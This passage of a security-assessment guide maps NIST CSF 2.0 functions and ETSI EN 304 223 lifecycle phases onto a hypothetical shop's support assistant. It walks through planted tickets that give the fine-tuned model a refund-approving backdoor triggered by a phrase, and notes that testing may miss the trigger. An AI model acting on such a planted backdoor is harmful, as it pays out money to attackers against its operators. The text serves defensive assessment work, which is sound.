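Fixed limits avoid this problem. The alert for more than 30 refunds in an hour does not depend on last week's figures, although the shop has to review it as sales grow. The shop can also monitor the assistant with questions whose correct answers it already knows:

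- *The monitoring system sends the assistant the same 100 test messages every night.*
- *The engineer on duty receives an alert when the assistant gives the wrong decision on more than three of them.*

The wording of the replies can vary as long as the decisions are correct. Detect is therefore still a suitable heading, but the shop has to define an adverse event more by its effects, such as money paid or data disclosed, than by unusual activity.

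### Respond: containing and removing a learned fault

If an attacker has planted tickets that taught the assistant to approve any refund request containing a certain phrase, the backdoor is in the model's weights. Disconnecting one server will not contain it if other servers run the same model.

The Secure entry for RS.MI-01, on containing incidents, states that the methods are the same as for other systems, but that incidents caused by AI can move faster than people. This is mostly reasonable for the shop, since staff can stop the backdoor from costing the shop money by disconnecting the refund service from the assistant. The entry for ID.IM-04, on incident plans, is more specific and includes reducing the model's access to data, tools and networks.

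RS.MI-02 covers eradication, which means removing the fault, and its Secure entry has priority 3 and the standard phrase. On an ordinary server, staff might delete a malicious program and change the passwords. Deleting the planted tickets, however, doesn't change the model's weights. The shop has to train a new version without those tickets or stop using the fine-tuned model.

The Defend entry for the same subcategory mentions poisoned training data as a root cause to address. But a poisoned model needs the same kind of repair whether it sorts security alerts or answers customers, so the standard phrase under Secure looks like a mistake here. An assessor who relied on that phrase could accept a clean-up that left the backdoor in place.

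Two items would make up for this:

- *Staff can withdraw a given version of the model from every server within 15 minutes.*
- *No model in use was trained on a ticket that the shop has identified as planted.*

The assessor can check the second item only if the data inventory links tickets to model versions. This helps explain why RS.AN-07, on preserving incident data, is one of just two Respond subcategories with priority 1. Its entry calls for records of which dataset and settings produced a model, and when. The other priority 1 subcategory, RS.AN-03, covers finding the cause of an incident, which may require new tools and expertise.

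### Recover: no version known to be clean

Suppose the shop fine-tunes its model every month and discovers the backdoor in October. The earliest planted ticket it can find is in the March training data. All eight versions from March to October are suspect, and so is February's if the investigators may have missed an earlier ticket.

A cryptographic hash, the usual check on a backup, can show that the February file is identical to the one the shop approved, but not that the model was free of backdoors at the time. Testing may also miss a backdoor if no tester happens to use the trigger phrase.

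Megas and colleagues describe three levels of difficulty in recovery. In the simplest cases, an organisation restores data, updates software or changes credentials. In harder cases it returns to an older version, and in the hardest it retrains the model completely. Under RC.RP-03, which covers checking backups before use, they note that the data itself may have caused the incident and may need to be changed. But the Secure entry for RC.RP-05, which covers checking restored systems, contains only the standard phrase. As with eradication, the relevant warning, about poisoning that remains after restoration, is under Defend.

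Recover is the function where the draft's Secure entries offer the least help, with no priority 1 subcategories and only two pieces of AI-specific advice. The shop should probably raise RC.RP-03 and RC.RP-05 to priority 1, since it trains on text that anybody can submit. It also needs a way to keep working while it investigates:

- *Staff can run the assistant on the supplier's original model, without the shop's fine-tuning.*
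- *Support staff can handle all refund requests by hand for two weeks.*

The supplier's model could have faults, but none that came from the shop's tickets. The checklist should record which tests any restored version passed, because evidence may never be able to establish that the restored model is clean.

### Where testing before release belongs

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly when its inputs are unusual or hostile. Testing it before release is central to AI security, partly because it can be difficult or even impossible to know what a change will do without making it and testing the resulting system, as Megas and colleagues write under ID.RA-07.

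The AI RMF puts such tests under Measure. CSF 2.0 has no testing function and spreads the work over several subcategories:

| Part of the work | CSF 2.0 | Secure priority | Check item for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses | ID.RA-01 | 1 | Testers have tried every attack on the shop's test list against the version awaiting release |
| Learning from the results | ID.IM-02 | 3 | Every successful attack has a recorded decision on what to change |
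| Building tests into development | PR.PS-06 | 2 | The release script blocks any version that revealed another customer's details during testing |

The draft's clearest description of a release test is again in a Defend entry, the one for PR.PS-06, which recommends prompt tests, tests with hostile inputs and "evaluation gates" that can block deployment. ID.IM-02 has priority 3 and the standard phrase under Secure, though its general considerations call for AI red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Participants in the January workshop told NIST that testing and managing AI systems was a common challenge.

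A good test also needs a suitable measure of success. Megas and colleagues warn that accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is often not enough. Suppose 40 of 1,000 test messages are hostile. A filter that blocks nothing is right about the other 960, so its accuracy is 96% even though it misses all 40 hostile messages.

Two other measures are more informative. Precision is the share of blocked messages that really were hostile, and recall is the share of hostile messages that the filter blocked. Compare two filters on the same 1,000 messages:

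| | Messages blocked | Hostile messages blocked | Precision | Recall | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 64 | 32 | 50% | 80% | 8 |
| Filter B | 25 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 20 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum. Both filters score about 0.62, although B misses two and a half times as many attacks. Megas and colleagues caution that F1 can hide such differences when one kind of error matters more. The shop's check item should therefore set a minimum recall, and a separate item should limit how many honest customers the filter blocks.

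Adding Testing as a seventh function would make the results impossible to compare directly with other assessments based on CSF 2.0, and would separate tests from the controls they examine. Keeping the three subcategories and marking their items "Measure" in the AI RMF function column lets an assessor find all the tests together. The decision to release the system based on those tests comes under Manage.

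### The arguments for keeping the functions

Most of the support for using the CSF is practical. Organisations that already follow it can add AI to an existing programme, with people, reports and budgets in place. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Snyder and Patrick, 2026) records that participants at NIST's first workshop on the profile, in April 2025, discussed comments on an earlier concept paper. One of the main messages was to "not reinvent the wheel". Friedman (2025), in *NIST launches work to develop artificial intelligence profile of cybersecurity framework*, reported that stakeholders wanted NIST to extend existing frameworks to cover AI-specific risks. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* said the draft would probably be familiar to organisations already using CSF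 2.0.

The functions also give security staff and AI engineers a common vocabulary. If both groups know what Respond covers, they can agree more easily on who withdraws a faulty model. According to NIST, participants in the January workshop thought the profile was on track to provide consistent terms for AI across industries.

Finally, the functions cover organisation-wide work such as staff training, which Ee and colleagues also see as a strength. This work helps against attacks that use no special AI technique, such as a thief downloading the shop's weights with a stolen password.

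The first of these arguments has the best support because the draft found no need for new methods in more than half of the subcategories. But that finding comes from a team that set out to apply the CSF, and people who attend NIST workshops probably already know the framework. Neither source compares assessments that used these functions with assessments that used something else.

### The arguments against

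One objection is that the functions are too general to help with AI. Participants at the January workshop on NIST's Cyber AI Profile asked for practical, implementation-level material, especially for smaller organisations, but they also asked NIST not to make the profile too specific, because details would soon be out of date. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists both the profile's stability over time and more specific guidance among the main themes. A checklist can deal with this conflict by keeping the functions as stable headings and revising the items beneath them. NIST's control overlays are meant to supply more of the technical detail.

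Another objection concerns agents, AI systems that act with some independence. CSF 2.0 refers to "users, services, and hardware", and an agent is technically a service but can act like a user. The January participants thought agents might need special treatment in all three focus areas and wanted more examples. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile* asked for the profile to cover the problem of telling human and AI identities apart.

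The draft already does part of this. It recommends unique, traceable identities for AI systems (PR.AA-01) and separate monitoring of their network traffic (DE.CM-01). But it acknowledges under ID.AM-03 that traffic from outside is hard to classify as human or automated. The shop can give its own assistant a separate account, but it may not know whether a customer asking for a refund is somebody else's agent. New items under Protect and Detect could address this gap in the advice without a new function.

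A harder objection to answer is that the CSF depends on distinguishing attacks from ordinary failures. If the assistant refunds the wrong order, the shop may not know at first whether the assistant followed a hostile instruction or misunderstood an honest customer. The practical solution is to send every wrong refund through the same process under Detect, and to move it to the list for non-security failures only after someone has ruled out an attack. Otherwise, an attacker could easily avoid a security investigation by making an attack look like a mistake.

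People who begin with the CSF may also overlook what it doesn't cover. The draft's scattered advice on prompts, eradication and testing shows how easily this could happen. None of the cases above needed a new function, but most needed checklist items that an assessor would not have written by rewording the subcategories and reading the Secure entries. The best course is to keep the six headings and read the whole row, including the Defend entry, before deciding that standard practices are enough.

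### The status of the draft

NIST published the draft on 16 December 2025 and accepted comments until 30 January 2026. It received more than 1,400 comments, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026). NIST then arranged three online working sessions for April and May (NIST, 2026). The sessions covered the wording of priorities and considerations, additions on agents and "zero trust" (an approach that checks every request, even from inside the network), and more convenient formats.

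NIST had planned to release the next version, the initial public draft, during 2026. By mid-November 2026 it had not released it, and it still gave the status of the project, now named Cyber SI Profile, as "Reviewing Comments". The counts above therefore describe a text that is likely to change, particularly since a whole working session covered its priorities and considerations. Anyone who copies a priority into a checklist should note that it comes from the December 2025 draft and check it against the next one. Megas and colleagues also intend to add references to the AI RMF once its revision is complete, which may make it easier to connect the CSF's scattered testing items with Measure.

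## Grouping controls by lifecycle stage

Sorting check items by function does not specify when an assessor should check them, and some items become impossible to check if the assessor waits too long. Suppose the online shop adds product reviews from a public website to its fine-tuning data. When collecting the reviews, an engineer can easily record the address of every page and save a copy. A year later, the website may have changed or deleted the pages, and without a record nobody can show what the shop downloaded.

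The European standard EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires developers to document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. The stated reason is that people usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. ETSI also recommends recording each source's address and the date and time of collection, so developers can later check whether a reported attack affected their data.

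### Why the timing of a check matters

The evidence available to an assessor changes over an AI system's lifecycle. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) divides the lifecycle into four "observation windows". At the design stage, an assessor can learn about the system's architecture, training data and intended use. At deployment, the assessor can also learn who actually uses the system and which other systems it connects to. Incident reports and performance figures become available during operation. The fourth window covers outside conditions such as regulation and new technology. The paper proposes that a design-stage assessment use only design-stage information, to prevent "temporal leakage", in which later knowledge influences an earlier judgement.

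The idea comes from educational analytics, but it also suits security. An assessor who reviews the design of the shop's assistant in March cannot ask for refund logs, because they do not exist yet. In October, after the shop discovers a backdoor, the assessor should not accept a newly written report as proof that staff reviewed the tickets in March.

*Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) applies a similar principle to a questionnaire based on the AI RMF. It divides the questions into three stages: planning and design, data collection and model building, and deployment. Evaluators use only the questions for the current stage. One of its examples is Manage 4.1, on putting plans for monitoring after deployment into effect, which becomes relevant only once the system is in use. However, if nobody asks about monitoring until then, the shop may launch without a plan. Two items with different dates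 would avoid this:

- *The shop has approved a plan for monitoring the assistant.* The assessor checks this before launch.
- *Staff carried out every check in the monitoring plan last month.* The assessor checks this in operation.

Early checks may also save money. The British and American cybersecurity agencies, NCSC and CISA, say in their *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (November 2023) that secure design will "prevent costly redesigns later". The general claim that faults cost much more to fix late has less support than its popularity suggests. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) reviewed the software engineering literature and found the evidence "both very sparse and very old". Nearly every citation led back to one book, *Software Engineering Economics*, or to related works. In data from NASA's Johnson Space Flight Center, certain non-critical defects took an average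 of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it, only 25% longer.

Those figures come from conventional software. For an AI system, how much extra work a late fix takes probably depends on the fault. An engineer can add a limit to the refund service after launch with about the same effort as before, although the shop may lose money in the meantime. Removing a planted ticket takes a few seconds before fine-tuning, but afterwards the shop has to replace the whole model. The argument that late fixes take more work is therefore strongest for items about training data.

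### How the standard developed

Few assessment frameworks used to sort their questions by lifecycle stage. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 frameworks from governments, companies and non-profits, collected in November 2022. Seven named no lifecycle stages. The other nine made clear when they applied, but only one, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, sorted its assessment by stage. A Dutch framework on fundamental rights used the broader headings of input, throughput and output. Five frameworks grouped their questions by ethical principle instead.

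Xia and colleagues recommended organising assessments by principle, stakeholder and stage. Their sample covered responsible AI in general, not just security, so it does not show how security teams arranged their own checklists at the time.

The NCSC and CISA guidelines came out a year after that search and group 17 topics under four stages. The UK government then drafted a code of practice with 12 principles and asked for comments between May and August 2024. It received 123 responses, and 80% of those who answered the question supported its plan to publish a voluntary code and turn it into a global standard.

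The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) describes several changes that affect who has to do what, and when:

- A thirteenth principle covers the end of a system's life. Some respondents had asked for this, and the UK had supported an international declaration whose definition of the lifecycle can include it.
- "Data controllers" became "data custodians", because the original term already has a meaning in data protection law.
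- The definition of a developer now includes anyone who adapts a model, which brings in companies like the shop.
- Guidance for users on how to use an AI system went from a recommendation to a requirement.

The UK government published the final version of its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025. It divides the AI lifecycle into five phases, although the government acknowledged that international frameworks had "no consistent view" of what forms the lifecycle. In April 2025, ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification based on the code, with 13 principles and 72 items. ETSI adopted the specification's successor, EN 304 223, as a European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. In January 2026, the trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new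 European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the UK would update its code to match.

### The principles and who must follow them

EN 304 223 sets minimum security requirements for AI systems, except those that academics build only for research and do not intend to deploy. Each of its 13 principles contains between two and nine provisions. Most principles also have a line that names the roles with primary responsibility:

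| Phase | Principle | Provisions | Roles named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | 5 | Developers, system operators, data custodians |
| Design | 2. Design for security | 9 | Developers, system operators |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 7 | Developers, system operators |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 5 | Developers, system operators |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 7 | Developers, system operators, data custodians |
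| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 6 | Developers, system operators |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | Developers, system operators, data custodians |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 6 | Developers |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 6 | Developers, system operators |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | 5 | None |
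| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and patches | 4 | Developers, system operators |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 4 | Developers, system operators |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | Developers, system operators |

Developers build or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy it and keep it running, and data custodians manage the permissions and integrity of its data. One organisation can have several roles. The shop is a developer because it fine-tunes the model, a system operator because it runs the assistant, and the data custodian for its tickets. Its supplier is also a developer.

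An assessor should take the role from each provision and use the line of roles above it only as a guide. The line for Principle 7 includes data custodians, but none of the principle's six provisions gives them a task. The line for Principle 2 omits them, yet provision 5.1.2-5 requires them to ensure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. Principle 10 has no such line, although its provisions give duties to system operators and, in some cases, developers.

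The checklist should also record requirements and recommendations as separate results. In the UK government's definitions, as is usual in standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions in EN 304 223, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should". Four of these 49 contain both, so the assessor has to split them. Under provision 5.1.2-7, for example, a company that works with an outside provider *shall* investigate it and *should* ensure that it follows the standard. A company that investigated its provider but accepted one that ignores the standard met the requirement but not the recommendation.

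### The five phases applied to the support assistant

In the design phase, people decide whether to build the system, identify what could go wrong and set how much the system may do. Provision 5.1.2-6 requires them to give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems and to assess the risks of those permissions.

- *The shop assessed the risks of the assistant's access to the refund service before granting it.* The assessor compares the date of the risk assessment with the date on which the account received access.

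The development phase covers building, training, documenting and testing. Provision 5.2.2-3 requires developers to create separate environments for development and tuning, and to keep training data there unless it is based on public data.

- *No copy of the fine-tuning tickets exists on the servers that answer customers.* The assessor searches those servers for the dataset.

This standard's deployment provisions mostly cover what users need to know. Under provision 5.3.1-1, system operators must explain where and how they will use, access and store users' data, including for retraining.

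- *The chat window displays a notice that the shop trains the assistant on customers' messages.* The assessor opens a chat as a customer would.

The maintenance phase covers updates and monitoring. Provision 5.4.2-1 requires system operators to log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents.

- *The log links every refund to the conversation that led to it.* The assessor matches the refund service's records for one week against the log.

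End of life begins when an organisation retires a model or transfers it to someone else. Provision 5.5.1-2 requires the organisation to involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

- *No storage account contains the retired model or the tickets used to train it.* The assessor goes through the data inventory and looks in each location.

Neither end-of-life provision mentions the retired system's access to other services. If the assistant's old account still works, a thief with its password could continue to issue refunds, so the shop needs another item: *The refund service rejects the retired assistant's credentials.*

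ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a starting point for turning the other provisions into check items. It gives examples of ways to meet each provision of the earlier technical specification, and its numbering matches that of EN 304 223. A separate ETSI specification, TS 104 216, covers how to evaluate conformity.

### What the uneven counts mean

Counting the provisions in the text gives a very uneven distribution:

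| Phase | Provisions | With "shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Development | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 49 | 23 |

Design and development account for 57 of the 72 provisions, or 79%. Much of this imbalance comes from where ETSI placed the provisions, so it doesn't show that little can go wrong after launch or that an assessor has little to do then. ETSI put the requirements for incident management and recovery plans (5.2.2-5) and for disaster recovery plans (5.2.1-3) in the development stage, because people have to write these plans before they need them. Staff training is in the design stage, though it has to continue for as long as the system runs. The duty to tell users about a coming model update is also in the development stage, as part of the principle on supply chains.

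The 2023 guidelines from NCSC and CISA cover many of the same subjects but spread them almost evenly, with four topics each under design, development, and operation and maintenance, and five under deployment. They put infrastructure, incident procedures and pre-release security evaluation under deployment. If ETSI had also put its principles on infrastructure and testing there, which have six provisions each, development would have 19 provisions and deployment 17.

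The phase headings are therefore a poor guide to what an assessor should check on a particular date. An assessor preparing for launch who reads only the deployment phase will find five provisions about communication and support. A note there points to testing before deployment, but the testing provisions are in the previous phase. Sorting the provisions by function as well would make the incident and recovery plans easier to find.

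Maintenance still seems thin, even allowing for where provisions are placed. Five of its eight provisions are only recommendations. System operators must keep logs, but analysing them is only recommended, and no provision explicitly requires anyone to read them. Testing a major update as if it were a new model is also just a recommendation in this phase. The shop should treat log analysis and update testing as requirements, since limiting its refund losses would otherwise depend on a customer or an accountant noticing the problem.

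The number of provisions in each phase also doesn't measure the amount of work involved. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires a system to withstand hostile attacks, unexpected inputs and failures, which could take a team months, while Provision 5.1.1-2.1 only recommends sending security news through several channels.

### Four ways to divide the lifecycle

ETSI's phases are one of several current models. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard numbered 22989, describes eight stages. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the US research organisation, has four. The models place the same activities differently:

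| Model | Stages | Fine-tuning | Testing before release | Switching the system off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI | Design, development, deployment, maintenance, end of life | Development | Development | End of life |
| NCSC and CISA | Design, development, deployment, operation and maintenance | Choice in design, records in development | Deployment | No stage of its own |
| ISO/IEC | Inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, retirement | Design and development, or operation if the system learns continuously | Verification and validation | Retirement |
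| RAND | Design, develop, deploy, operate | Develop | Develop | No stage of its own |

Fine-tuning appears in more than one stage partly because it involves several decisions. Under the 2023 guidelines, teams choose between a new, an existing and a fine-tuned model during design, and record the source of the fine-tuning data during development. RAND places fine-tuning between initial training and evaluation, and draws arrows in both directions because teams repeat all three. RAND also expects most kinds of control to recur in several stages, since they take a different form in each.

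Converting one lifecycle model into another by matching stage names does not work well. ETSI maps its five phases to only four of the eight ISO/IEC stages, leaving inception, verification and validation, continuous validation, and re-evaluation without a counterpart. Newer models still divide the lifecycle differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses seven stages, from "value proposition" (whether the system should include AI) to monitoring, and has no stage for retirement.

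ETSI's five phases are a sensible choice for a security checklist because they come with provisions and include the end of life. An organisation that already uses another lifecycle model can keep its own stage names and add the ETSI provision number to each item. Giving every item a due date matters more than which model it uses. A good due date is the last point at which passing the check still prevents the problem, which for the ticket review is the start of fine-tuning.

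Organisations can enforce these dates with gates, which are decision points between stages where work continues only if the assessment result is satisfactory. *AI Asset Management for Manufacturing (AIM4M)* (2025) describes a process with four phases, eleven stages and several quality gates. At the first gate, a team needs approval for development before it receives the resources to turn a prototype into a full-scale system. The shop could manage with three gates, placed before fine-tuning, before release and before closing down an old version.

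A gate only works if a change passes through it, and several common changes to AI systems do not follow the stages in order.

### Retraining on customers' messages

The shop fine-tunes its assistant every month. Under ETSI's phases, the assistant has been in maintenance since launch, but each month's training is development work and can introduce new poisoned data. ETSI requires organisations to repeat their data checks whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. It also requires developers to run tests, as part of a security assessment, on every model they release to users. The shop therefore cannot rely on the previous month's test results.

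The recommendation to retest after "major" updates could suggest otherwise, because the standard does not define the word. Someone at the shop might call a monthly training run minor and skip the tests. It would be safer to count every change to the weights as major, since a single month's planted tickets might be enough to create a backdoor. The checklist should also cover the order of events:

- *For every version of the fine-tuned model, the ticket review ended before fine-tuning began.*

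For each version, the assessor compares the review date with the date training started. If the review date is missing or later, the statement is false.

The assistant could instead learn from every conversation as it happened, which ISO/IEC calls continuous learning and places in the operation phase. The shop would then need an automatic check on each message before the model learned from it. Monthly batches make that check unnecessary, but the system still needs checks between batches. *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025) points out that ISO's guidance applies continuous validation even to systems that do not learn continuously. The shop's nightly test messages would provide this validation.

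### A supplier changes the model

Suppose the shop stops running its own model and sends customers' messages to one that the supplier hosts. The supplier then replaces that model with a newer version under the same name. The shop has released nothing, so the change passes through none of the shop's gates, but the assistant may now follow hostile instructions that the old version ignored.

ETSI requires developers and system operators to rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use. System operators must also tell users before they update a model. The shop can do neither in time if it does not know that the supplier is changing the model. The standard recommends, but does not require, that developers help by offering previews and "versioned APIs", which let a customer stay on a specified version. The shop therefore has to get the supplier's commitment to this in the contract.

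- *Every request from the assistant names a fixed version of the supplier's model.* The assessor reads the configuration and a sample of logged requests.
- *The supplier's contract requires 30 days' notice before it changes or withdraws that version.* The signed contract settles this.

The nightly test messages give some protection if the supplier breaks its promise, but 100 messages could easily miss a change that affects only unusual requests.

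According to *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI*, ISO/IEC 22989 places replacing a model with a more advanced one under retirement, while the paper's own scheme places it under maintenance. An instruction to "repeat the maintenance checks" could therefore mean different things to the shop and its supplier. Naming the event and listing the items to check again is clearer than using a stage name.

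### The assistant gets a new tool

Now suppose the shop lets the assistant change delivery addresses. The model's weights stay the same, so a rule that requires tests only after the model changes would not apply.

The new tool also makes an existing one riskier. A dishonest customer could ask the assistant to redirect a parcel to a friend, then claim a refund because the parcel never reached the address on the original order. The courier's records would support the claim. Testing only the address tool would probably miss this fraud, because it uses both tools.

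ETSI requires threat modelling, an analysis of how someone might attack the system, for risks that arise from a new or updated setting at any stage of the lifecycle. ETSI lists both that provision and the one on permissions under the design phase, so the shop has to return to design controls when it adds the new tool, even though the system is already in use. The shop then has to add the connection to its inventory and test the two tools together.

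- *The shop approved a revised threat model before it connected the newest tool.*

A series of small additions may also call for a broader review. *Fair by design* (2024), which is about fairness, notes that significant updates can lead affected people to ask again whether the system is appropriate at all. If the shop approved an assistant to answer questions and later gave it control over money and parcels, the original decision to build it does not cover those uses.

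### Which event reopens which phase

When something changes, the assessor can find the earliest phase whose evidence is now out of date, reassess the affected items there, and then reassess any later items that depend on them. EN 304 223 does not list such changes, so the phases below are inferred from where the relevant provisions appear in the standard.

| Event | Earliest phase to reopen | What to check first | Provisions |
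|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on new tickets | Development | The new data, then the release tests | 5.2.1-4.1, 5.2.5-1 |
| A more sensitive kind of training data | Design | Whether the assistant's use suits the data | 5.1.2-5 |
| A change to the supplier's model | Development | Evaluations of the new version | 5.2.3-3 |
| A new tool or wider permissions | Design | Permissions and the threat model | 5.1.2-6, 5.1.3-1.1 |
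| An edit to the standing instructions | Design | The threat model, then the release tests | 5.1.3-1.1 |
| A newly discovered kind of attack | Design | The threat model and staff training | 5.1.3-1, 5.1.1-1 |
| The sale or retirement of a model | End of life | Disposal of data, weights and settings | 5.5.1-1, 5.5.1-2 |

The row on standing instructions could be excessive for small edits. ETSI treats prompts as part of a model's configuration, so even a spelling correction can count as an updated setting, but a full threat analysis for one would waste time. The shop could instead ask the editor for a one-line note on the purpose of the change and run the release tests automatically. NCSC and CISA also advise organisations to design their update procedures on the basis that changes to data, models or prompts can alter a system's behaviour.

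Reopening a phase may require repeating only some of its items. A "reopened by" column in the checklist can name the events that make each result out of date. For the refund limit, these would include a change to the refund service's code and the addition of a second service that can pay refunds. Fine-tuning would not be among them because the limit is outside the model, so the shop does not have to retest the limit every month.

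Some results go out of date without any event that staff would notice, for example when customers' habits gradually change or an attacker finds a new method. So each item also needs an expiry date. The shop could recheck its alert thresholds every six months, even if none of the events in the table has happened.

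## Combining functions and stages in one grid

An assessor can sort check items by both function and lifecycle stage in a grid. Each row is one of the six CSF 2.0 functions, and each column is a stage. A cell contains the items that serve that function and are due at that stage. For example, the online shop's alert for more than 30 refunds in an hour goes in the Detect row and the deployment column, because it has to work before the first customer uses the assistant.

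A total for one function doesn't show when its controls apply. Twelve Detect items may seem like enough, but if they all concern live conversations, nobody at the shop would notice a thief copying the ticket dataset during fine-tuning. Counting items by stage alone can also miss gaps in what the controls do. For example, twenty maintenance items may include none on restoring the assistant after an attack.

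Ee and colleagues applied the functional and lifecycle groupings in turn to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. They found room for further commitments on a culture of risk management, on pre-deployment reviews that depend on risk assessment results, and on post-deployment monitoring and incident response. The last two gaps each pair a type of activity with a lifecycle stage, as a cell in the grid does.

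### Building the grid

The items themselves should stay in an ordinary table with one item per line, because fifteen of them in a single cell would be unreadable. A spreadsheet can then count the items for each combination of function and stage. Building the table takes five steps:

1. Write each item as a single claim.
2. Give it one function, using the CSF 2.0 subcategories to settle doubtful cases.
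3. Give it the stage in which it first falls due.
4. Name one owner, who keeps the control working and supplies the evidence.
5. Record the type of evidence.

Six of the shop's items would look like this:

| Check item | Function | Stage | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop assessed the risks of the assistant's access to the refund service before granting it | Identify | Design | Security lead | Dated document |
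| Every ticket in the fine-tuning data has passed a documented review | Protect | Development | Data manager | Review records |
| The engineer on duty receives an alert when the assistant issues more than 30 refunds in an hour | Detect | Deployment | Operations engineer | Test |
| Staff can withdraw a given version of the model from every server within 15 minutes | Respond | Deployment | Operations engineer | Timed exercise |
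| Staff opened every alert within one working day last month | Detect | Maintenance | Support manager | Timestamps |
| The refund service rejects the retired assistant's credentials | Protect | End of life | Payments engineer | Test |

The owner should be a particular post. ETSI's roles are too broad for this purpose, since the shop has three of them at once.

The assessor can use the evidence column to see what to arrange. Tests need a copy of the system, exercises need staff time, and records are useful only if someone started keeping them early enough. The column can also reveal a weak checklist. If every item in a cell relies on documents, passing them all shows what the shop planned but not whether the plan works.

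### The 72 ETSI provisions in the grid

ETSI assigns each provision of EN 304 223 to a phase but not to a function. The classification below, which is original and unofficial, keeps each provision in ETSI's phase and gives it a single primary function.

Three conventions cover many of the difficult cases. Most provisions about suppliers and bought-in components count as Govern, which contains CSF 2.0's supply-chain category. Tests count as Identify because they find weaknesses. Notices and guidance for users count as Protect because they help people use the system safely, although the nearest CSF category, awareness and training, covers an organisation's own personnel.

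| Function | Design | Development | Deployment | Maintenance | End of life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Identify | 6 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| Protect | 14 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 32 |
| Detect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Respond | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recover | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 31 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 72 |

The provisions behind each number are:

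| Cell | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Govern, design | 5.1.2-1.1, 5.1.2-4, 5.1.2-5.1, 5.1.2-7, 5.1.3-3 |
| Govern, development | 5.2.2-6, 5.2.3-1, 5.2.3-2, 5.2.3-2.1 |
| Identify, design | 5.1.2-1, 5.1.3-1, 5.1.3-1.1, 5.1.3-1.3, 5.1.3-2, 5.1.4-4 |
| Identify, development | 5.2.1-1, 5.2.1-3, 5.2.2-4, 5.2.2-5, 5.2.3-3, 5.2.4-1, 5.2.4-1.1, 5.2.4-2, 5.2.4-2.1, all six in 5.2.5 |
| Identify, maintenance | 5.4.1-2, 5.4.1-3 |
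| Identify, end of life | 5.5.1-1, 5.5.1-2 |
| Protect, design | All five in 5.1.1, 5.1.2-2, 5.1.2-3, 5.1.2-5, 5.1.2-6, 5.1.3-1.2, 5.1.4-1, 5.1.4-2, 5.1.4-3, 5.1.4-5 |
| Protect, development | 5.2.1-2, 5.2.1-4, 5.2.1-4.1, 5.2.1-4.2, 5.2.2-1, 5.2.2-2, 5.2.2-3, 5.2.3-2.2, 5.2.3-4, 5.2.4-1.2, 5.2.4-3 |
| Protect, deployment | 5.3.1-1, 5.3.1-2, 5.3.1-2.1, 5.3.1-2.2 |
| Protect, maintenance | 5.4.1-1, 5.4.1-1.1, 5.4.2-1 |
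| Detect, design | 5.1.3-4 |
| Detect, maintenance | 5.4.2-2, 5.4.2-3, 5.4.2-4 |
| Respond, deployment | 5.3.1-3 |
| Recover, development | 5.2.1-3.1 |

Only six of ETSI's provisions (8%) fall under Detect, Respond and Recover, compared with 32 of the 106 subcategories (30%) in CSF 2.0. All six are recommendations, so an organisation could meet every requirement in the standard without meeting a single provision whose main purpose is to detect an attack, contain it or restore the system. It would still have logs and tested plans for incidents and recovery, because ETSI requires both, but the logs count as Protect and the plans as Identify. This pattern is not visible from ETSI's phase headings alone.

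At least 31 of the 72 provisions could reasonably go under another function:

| Provisions | Placed under | Could also go under |
|---|---|---|
| Seven notices to users: 5.1.4-5, 5.2.3-2.2, 5.2.3-4, 5.3.1-1, 5.3.1-2, 5.3.1-2.1, 5.3.1-2.2 | Protect | Govern |
| Nine tests and verifications: 5.1.4-4, 5.2.3-3, all of 5.2.5, 5.4.1-2 | Identify | Protect, as part of secure development |
| Incident and recovery plans: 5.2.1-3, 5.2.2-5 | Identify | Respond or Recover |
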